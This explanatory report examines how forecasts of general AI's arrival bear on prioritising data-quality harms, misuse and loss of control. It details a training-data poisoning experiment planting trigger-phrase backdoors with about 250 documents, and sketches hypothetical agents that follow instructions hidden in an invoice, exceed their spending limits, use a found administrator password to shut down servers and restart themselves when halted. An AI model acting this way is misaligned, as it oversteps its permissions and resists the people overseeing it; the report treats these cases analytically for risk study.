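# Timelines to general AI and the choice of which near-term AI risks to prioritise

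## What the dispute is about

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence covers harms that have already happened, such as welfare offices wrongly accusing claimants of fraud, and harms that nobody has yet seen, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. People who work on these risks mostly agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about which dangers should get money, staff and legislation first. Much of the disagreement depends on when, if ever, developers will build general AI. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters call an estimate of its arrival date a timeline.

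A national regulator has money for one new team of thirty people. The team could audit the software that employers use to screen job applicants and that welfare offices use to flag suspected fraud. Or it could test frontier models, the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to see whether they can evade human supervision or help someone make a pathogen. If the regulator expects general AI around 2060, audits would protect applicants and claimants from the first year, and model testing could wait until models are closer to the eventual technology. If it expects general AI in 2029, it will probably have no working tests when it needs them unless it starts now, because hiring testers, negotiating access to the models and deciding what should follow from a failed test might take two years.

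The regulator's choice depends on its timeline, and also on how bad it thinks each harm would be, how much thirty people could do about it, and whether it expects models to become dangerous in one field, such as computer intrusion, well before they become general. Even if those other judgements stay the same, a change in timeline can reasonably change which risks it prioritises.

### Three sources of harm

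A data-quality failure is harm caused by an AI system's data being wrong, unrepresentative, mislabelled or tampered with. For example, an employer trains a screening program on the CVs of its past hires, most of whom were men, and the program marks down applicants who mention a women's football team. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a student's voice from a video and uses it to phone her parents and ask for bail money.

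Loss of control is harm by an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not authorise, and that they cannot easily stop. In a small case, a company might tell a software agent, a program that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions, to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it to shut down other departments' servers, and restarts itself when an engineer halts it. The company might lose an afternoon's work. The worry about general AI is that a system better than its supervisors at most of the relevant work could behave in the same way.

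All three can occur in a single event. For example, an insurer lets an AI agent read and pay claims. A fraudster hides instructions in the text of an invoice, which is misuse. The insurer passes documents to the agent unchecked, so the agent works from corrupted data. It follows the hidden instructions, raises its own spending limit to complete the payments, and reissues the transfers that a clerk cancels. Careless deployment lets each step lead to the next. Two investigators could reasonably file the same case under different headings, and their statistics on the causes of AI harm would then differ.

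### What forecasters mean by general AI

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), used two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labour" exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

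The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, based on a question about tasks, and of full automation by 2116, based on a question about occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are about 70 years apart, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed a series on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Some may also have taken adoption into account, although the question's wording excluded it.

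Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make that misreading in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the survey had told respondents to ignore. At one point they also attach the survey's results to a much lower bar for high-level machine intelligence, the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. According to the report, language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed and checked it. Even specialists writing about the importance of definitions can mix them up, so newspaper claims about when experts expect AGI deserve some suspicion.

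The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events) when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. That agreement could come later than the system itself. A footnote gives a stricter test, which compares the system with the top human performance.

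The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the single threshold in favour of milestones. The project's forecasters are interested in AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing better AI systems, because it could make later progress much faster. Three of their milestones matter most for the dispute:

- **Automated Coder.** In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) this is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
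- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** This system can automate AI research entirely and make the human researchers obsolete. Beyond coding, it must choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's research staff would if every one of them were as skilled as the best.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** This system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a working test, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once.

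In a later update, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean only the last of these, and its forecasters state that their dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed the work and the date passed, the forecast would not have failed.

Other definitions include the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also lists definitions based on economic results, including one of $100 billion in profits. The same system can meet one definition and fail another. A system that matched the best human experts at every remote job, but cost ten times as much as they do and could not wire a house, could count as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test on cost, and the AI Impacts test on both cost and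 wiring.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even forecasters who share a definition of general AI may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* begins when businesses build the ability into widely used products or daily work. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, and economists usually forecast transformation. A computer scientist may therefore predict general AI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right.

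People also disagree about how long the gaps will last. Diffusion, the economists' term for a technology's spread from invention into products, organisations and daily work, can be slow. Sarma and colleagues recount that in American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. But software spreads faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help deploy itself.

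The stage of AI development that matters depends on the harm. A dangerous model can be stolen or slip its restrictions before it has any customers, so a regulator worried about either has to watch for capability. A labour ministry can wait for signs of transformation and will usually have time to respond. Auditors of hiring software are concerned with how systems far short of general AI are deployed. Sarma and colleagues add that dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology or persuasion may arrive before general AI on any definition. They also cite policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of general AI and the lead time they thought they had. Those were role-playing exercises, and officials with real budgets might behave differently, but the result fits the regulator's problem of deciding which stage to watch for.

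### What a date means when it is a probability

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The result is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of arrival by any given year. Its median is the year by which that chance reaches 50%. For high-level machine intelligence, the median was 2047, more than twenty years after the 2023 survey, but the same curve gave a 10% chance by 2027.

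Distributions of this kind tend to be skewed. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates of mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 in a forecast centred on the automation of coding, though he has since shortened that forecast. The 10% date is five years before the median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it, so someone who plans only for 2032 is not prepared for the early date or the late one.

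Some medians also carry a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050, but only on the assumption that general AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying through gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional 75% date was 2065, which works out at about 60%, so the year of even odds without the condition falls somewhere between the two. (The sum is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

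In this report, short timelines have a median within about five years, and long timelines have a median more than about fifteen years away. A near-term risk is a harm that is already occurring or could occur within about three years, whatever its cause. Whether near-term risks include those of general AI depends on one's timeline, though commentators often treat the two as separate. They are separate for someone who sees almost no chance of general AI before 2040. But someone who puts a 20% chance on its arrival by late 2029 must count loss of control over general AI as a near-term risk, and weight it by roughly that probability when comparing it with harms that are certain. Existing harms would also continue after general AI arrived. For example, a welfare office that bought a far more capable system would still be feeding it the same faulty records.

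### How the dispute formed

The public dispute began in the spring of 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power that were already happening. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which convinced some readers that the danger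 was real, while others concluded that talk of extinction suited the companies. Both worries were common among researchers. In a survey by Grace and colleagues that autumn, more than half said that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about each of several scenarios, including false information and worsening inequality. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

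Over the following year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework that ties safeguards to specific dangerous abilities, which made it possible to act without agreeing on a date. The argument about dates continued. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects change over decades. The AI Futures Project's revised model of December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its forecasters moved their dates closer again during 2026, and subtitled their November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). By then researchers were also studying the order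 of priorities itself. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, which has repeated rounds so that participants can revise their answers after seeing those of others.

There are four positions in this dispute. Many people who study deployed systems think that poor data and careless deployment cause most of the present harm and should be fixed first. People who expect general AI to change the world slowly prioritise deliberate misuse. They want to build resilience, which is the ability of institutions to prevent, absorb and recover from harm without controlling who has the technology. People with short timelines think general AI is close enough that its expected arrival should determine priorities now. A fourth group designs capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability at which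 a developer or regulator must apply stated safeguards. This group would act on each ability as it appears, regardless of when general AI arrives.

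## The case that poor data and careless deployment cause most present harm

Hospitals, employers and public agencies already use software to rank people, and some of it ranks them wrongly. Researchers who prioritise fixing these systems argue that the work does not require a forecast of general AI, because the harm is happening now and usually has mundane causes, such as a badly chosen measure, an unrepresentative sample, or software that nobody tested on the people it would rank.

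AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, holds a version of this view. In its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized attention" that general AI receives while "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". They also accuse commentators of determinism, because they start from a guess that general AI might arrive and end by treating its arrival as a fact that policy must work around, although governments could promote or prevent it. This criticism fits executives who announce that they know how to build general AI, but it fits the AI Futures Project less well, since the project says its predicted dates depend on nobody slowing the work down.

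Loi and colleagues also distrust the arithmetic behind some arguments about extinction. If an action has a 1% chance of saving a future that would contain 100 trillion people, it saves a trillion lives on average, far more than any audit of hiring software could. They reply that the 1% is only an opinion, gathered by polling experts about something that has never happened, and that benefits to some people do not cancel a violation of other people's rights. This is a good answer to anyone whose case rests on the far future, but it does not answer someone who counts only people alive today and sees a real chance of catastrophe within ten years. Nor can a regulator avoid the judgement by refusing to state a probability. If it puts all thirty of its new staff on audits, it is acting as though general AI were far off, or as though thirty people could do nothing about it.

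Loi and colleagues also have an argument for people who worry about extinction. They argue that violations of rights can erode democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be unable to coordinate against an existential threat. They call this route to collapse about as plausible as one caused by an AI system with the wrong goals, but give no evidence for the comparison. They concede that only empirical research could establish how far longtermists neglect such routes.

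### How data lead to harmful decisions

To build a predictive system, a developer picks an outcome to predict (the target variable), collects past cases, labels each with its outcome, and fits a model to them. Any of these steps can go wrong.

The best-known example of a wrong target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost. Someone who is ill but rarely gets to see a doctor costs little, and American health care spends less on Black patients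 than on equally ill white patients. The program could therefore predict costs well and still rank Black patients too low.

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at one large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether patients with the same score were equally ill whatever their race. If R is the score and H a measure of illness, an unbiased score would satisfy

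E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

where E stands for the average. It did not. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26%.

The averages for the whole sample suggest how cost understated Black patients' illness. Their care cost about 12% more per year than White patients' care ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had nearly 60% more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). They also made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, as one would expect of people who see a doctor late.

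The team then simulated a fairer cut-off. According to NIHCM, an American health-care foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. Becker's Hospital Review reported this as 46% of all Black patients, which cannot be right, because that would be more than 5% of the whole sample and the automatic cut-off admits only 3%. Becker's also reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found 48,772 excess chronic conditions among Black patients, so the problem was not limited to one hospital.

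The cost records in this case were accurate, so an inspector checking them for errors would have passed the program. A bad label, by contrast, records the right thing inaccurately. One formula for estimating kidney function took race into account and gave Black patients higher values, and *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* links the formula to delays in referring them for transplants. If a hospital trained a new model on those estimates as if they were measurements, the model would learn the same error.

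An unrepresentative sample does harm because training rewards a low average error. Suppose a program learns to spot skin cancer from 9,500 photographs of pale skin and 500 of dark skin. An adjustment that removes one mistake per hundred on pale skin but adds ten per hundred on dark skin prevents 95 mistakes and causes 50, so training will favour it and the developer will see accuracy improve. Such uneven performance is common. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, models that predicted deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and worsening asthma performed worse for poorer patients, though a shortage of examples may not be the only reason.

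Feedback arises when a system's decisions determine what data it gets next. A hypothetical welfare office serves two districts of equal size, and 2% of claimants in each commit fraud. For a reason no one remembers, its software assigns 800 investigations to the first district and 200 to the second, and investigators find 16 frauds in the first and 4 in the second. When the office retrains the software on those results, it again assigns 80% of the investigations to the first district. The results seem to justify the original split, and honest claimants in the first district face four times as many investigations as those in the second.

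### Poisoned training data

Tampering is a particular worry with language models because developers train them on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents that create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison. If the required share were 0.1 per cent, for example, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in a dataset of 260 billion.

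In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three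 times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded writing, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200.

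Souly and colleagues found much the same with a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. The pattern also held during fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data. If this holds generally, developers cannot expect larger datasets to dilute the problem, because an attacker would need about the same number of poisoned documents and have more places to hide them.

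The result may not hold generally. The largest model in the experiment was small by frontier developers' standards, and producing gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour that is simple to teach. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training, though more training on clean text did gradually weaken the language-switching backdoor. In its account of the work, Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen document into the dataset, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to an attack.

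Two later papers complicate the result. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison depended on the model's size and how far its training had gone. Both papers set the amount of poison as a share of the data and used different attacks from the 2025 experiment, so neither refutes it, but they give reason not to assume that 250 documents is a fixed threshold.

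### Whether the failures persist

The health-care study used patient records that are now more than ten years old, and developers have had time to learn from its findings. Recent work suggests they have not solved the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) reports that most work on bias in health care has modified models or adjusted cut-offs, with "limited substantive efforts" to deal with the data. A systematic review published in June 2026, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, still lists unequal access to care and misdiagnosis among the likely results of biased training data, often occurring without the knowledge of the clinicians who use the system.

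People who agree that a system should be fair can disagree about what to measure, so an auditor has to choose a standard before reporting a failure. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes several standards. Demographic parity requires a system to select the same proportion of every group, while equalised odds requires it to have the same rates of correct and false alarms in every group. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another need extra care. A perfect predictor would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity. A hospital that forced it to meet demographic parity would have to turn away people who need the care or enrol people who don't.

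AlgorithmWatch examined the safeguards meant to limit election misinformation from language models during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. It found that they did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A developer that tests mainly with nationally famous politicians would miss this failure.

Some advocates are more confident than the evidence warrants. When the American civil-rights organisation NAACP published demands on health-care AI in January 2026, DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) opened with the 2019 study. Recent papers establish that the mechanisms still operate and that no routine check has become standard, but not how many people such systems harm each year or whether that number is falling.

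### What should come first on this view

The health-care case is also the best argument that these problems can be fixed. HealthExec reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the program to predict a combination of health and cost. Someone with access to the data had to ask what the target variable recorded, but the repair needed no new science. There is not yet a comparable figure for any proposal to keep general AI under control. A regulator that wants results from a staff of thirty could reasonably start with data audits, which compare a system's errors across groups and check its targets, labels and samples.

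Audits of deployed systems come after some people have been harmed, so AlgorithmWatch also develops tools for fundamental rights impact assessments. In these assessments, an organisation consults a range of people before using a system to work out whose rights the system could affect and how. The NAACP would go further by giving communities a veto over some uses.

A right of appeal lets a person challenge a decision, and it gives the organisation evidence that a feedback loop would otherwise hide, such as a run of successful appeals from one district. It would have done little for the hospital's patients, because nobody had told them about their scores. The right is worth little unless organisations must also tell people that a system has assessed them.

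If deployers were liable, the hospital, employer or agency would have to pay for the harm its system causes, which would give it a reason to demand test results before buying. But vendors usually keep their algorithms secret, and most customers have much less access to the inputs, scores and outcomes than Obermeyer and colleagues had. A hospital liable for a program it cannot inspect might just buy insurance and keep using the program, so liability works better if vendors must also disclose how they built and tested the product.

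These remedies are much better developed for scoring programs than for language models. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens to find 250 bad documents. Souly and colleagues list data filtering and backdoor detection as topics for future research. A data audit of the newest systems is therefore partly a research project, with some of the same uncertainty as research on general AI.

### Whether talk of future AI distracts from present harm

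Many people who hold this position also claim that talk of future catastrophe takes attention away from harm that is already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and responds to, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords gave policymakers a similar warning while accepting that catastrophe was possible.

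Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by feeding hype and investment and by making technology executives more prominent in debates over regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that these trends count as distraction only if they are real, talk of extinction caused them, and they leave less effort for present harms. The paper doubts that talk of extinction caused the growth in investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms, as could very abstract talk of future systems that plays down present harms.

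In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

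The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
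| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it. The only sign that it distracted them from immediate risks was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study. That result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level after adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The paper's title is slightly stronger than this evidence supports.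 Hoes and Gilardi themselves conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

The experiments cannot show what happens to budgets or legislation. They measured the opinions of paid online participants who had read a few headlines, whereas a minister hears from lobbyists and advisers for years. Participants could also rate extinction as more worrying without lowering their rating for bias, but money budgeted for one risk cannot be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, while leaving open its effect on institutions.

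Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed to AI safety research. That is a lot to spend on one side of the dispute, but it would be evidence of distraction only if some of it would otherwise have paid for audits and similar work, and the funder might have spent it on an unrelated cause such as malaria instead.

Recent European legislation is harder to interpret. The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for recruitment, credit, education and policing, where many of the failures described above can occur. Most of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that in late June the EU adopted a law delaying them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.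 The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, began in August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, the same day most of the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

The reported reasons for the EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules have nothing to do with general AI, so they don't support the critics' claim of distraction. The official explanation is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* called the original date practically impossible to meet. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions lobbying by large American and European technology companies.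 The EU's duties on general-purpose models also relate to present complaints about data, since they include documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of training content.

The new law also helps people already at risk. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it also lets developers and deployers of all AI systems, rather than only high-risk ones, use sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the law from the other direction. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the new law only gives Brussels more time.

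The reason for the delay hardly matters to someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects, and the delay's effects may last beyond 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although separate rules apply to public authorities. Vendors of recruitment software have therefore gained sixteen months to sell products that may never have to comply.

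### Harms that better data would not prevent

The main objection to this position is that many harms have little to do with faulty data. The software agent that shut down other departments' servers with a stray password could have done so even if its training data were accurate, representative and free of poisoned examples. Good data even help a fraudster who clones voices, because a model trained on more varied speech produces a more convincing fake. If such cases account for a growing share of harm, data audits will address less of the total.

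Defenders of the position can reply that it also covers careless deployment. Someone at the company let the agent run on a machine where it could find the password, and allowed it to act without approval. With an impact assessment, the company would have checked what the agent could reach, and liability would have given it a reason to take the findings seriously. Defenders can add that they claim to explain only most present harm, which can be roughly tested against incident records.

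The reply works when there is an organisation to assess and sue, but not against a criminal who runs a freely available model on his own computer, which is one reason other researchers would rather invest in resilience. It also works less well as systems become more capable, because assessors have to foresee what a system might do. A hospital's risk score can only put patients in the wrong order, and a careful assessor could list most of the ways this might hurt them. The assessor would struggle to do the same for an agent that can write its own programs and use any password it finds.

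## The case that misuse matters most and general AI will change the world slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve quickly. They want governments to build resilience against criminals whom audits cannot reach, rather than restrict access to AI.

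Their argument has four steps:

1. AI changes society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Each stage has its own speed limits.
2. The stages run slowest where mistakes cost most, as in medicine or driving.
3. A system's capability, meaning what it can do, differs from its power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. People can limit its power even while its capability grows.
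4. They can do this with ordinary engineering and management, such as audits, restricted permissions and fail-safes.

If these steps hold, AI does most of its good and harm after it is deployed, and people usually have time to respond. The arrival date of general AI then matters much less. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think people might not know, even afterwards, whether developers have built it.

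### Why the effects should take decades

Electricity took decades to raise productivity in factories because owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the building unchanged. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines, with power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, partly because organisations never write down much of what they know. A model has to learn this unwritten knowledge on the job, where errors cost money. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because companies could not safely put large numbers of half-trained cars on the road.

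Each stage also needs different evidence. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan proposes assessing methods with benchmarks, products with experiments on professionals, early adoption with surveys, and the final reorganisation with economic statistics. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which is weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. Forecasts that rely on exams can have the same weakness. The forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think this definition is too weak for the forecast to mean much.

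They have more direct evidence for high-stakes uses. They and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors were already treating.

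Some of this caution depends on law. Narayanan and Kapoor name the EU AI Act among the rules that slow adoption in high-stakes work, though the EU has since postponed most of the Act's duties for such work. Their list also describes what courts and agencies buy, which is weaker evidence about a doctor who can use a chatbot without going through a hospital's purchasing rules. In an American Medical Association survey that they cite, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

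### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they deny that AI's power must rise too. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, so they think a future AI system should be compared with a team of people using AI. Chess programs play so well that a human partner adds almost nothing, but they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess.

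Many people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power. They therefore focus on alignment, which is training a model to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in limits on what a system can do. Under the principle of least privilege, the software agent that found an administrator's password and shut down other departments' servers would have had access only to the machines its task required. A circuit breaker would have suspended it after an unusual number of shutdowns, and reversible commands would have let engineers restore the servers quickly. None of these measures requires the company to understand the agent's goals.

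These checks work only if companies are willing to use them. An agent with wide permissions gets more done, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a constant temptation to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. They expect the market to correct this, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. That is plausible for an agent that fails every week, but less plausible for one that works well for a year, by which time managers may have removed the checks as a nuisance, or for errors that mostly hurt people outside the company.

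### How the steps apply to each danger

Accidents come under the first step. If harm arises at deployment, the companies that build and deploy a system are best placed to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor give these companies the main responsibility and support safety regulation where market incentives fall short. They make an exception for a company so large that its failure could cause a catastrophe before it went out of business, and they propose stopping anyone from gaining such a position.

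The essay treats arms races, in which competitors deploy ever more powerful AI with too little oversight, as a problem for each industry's regulators. American meatpackers and steamboat operators also competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among four developers of self-driving cars, cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Results have been worse in social media, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Four car companies are too few to establish that cautious companies do better. The essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to deploy first may be greatest.

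People who consider misuse the main risk favour defences downstream of the model, between its output and the victim. Whether an ability is harmful depends on how someone uses it, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. A would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials and equipment after reading the instructions, so controls on those purchases work whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

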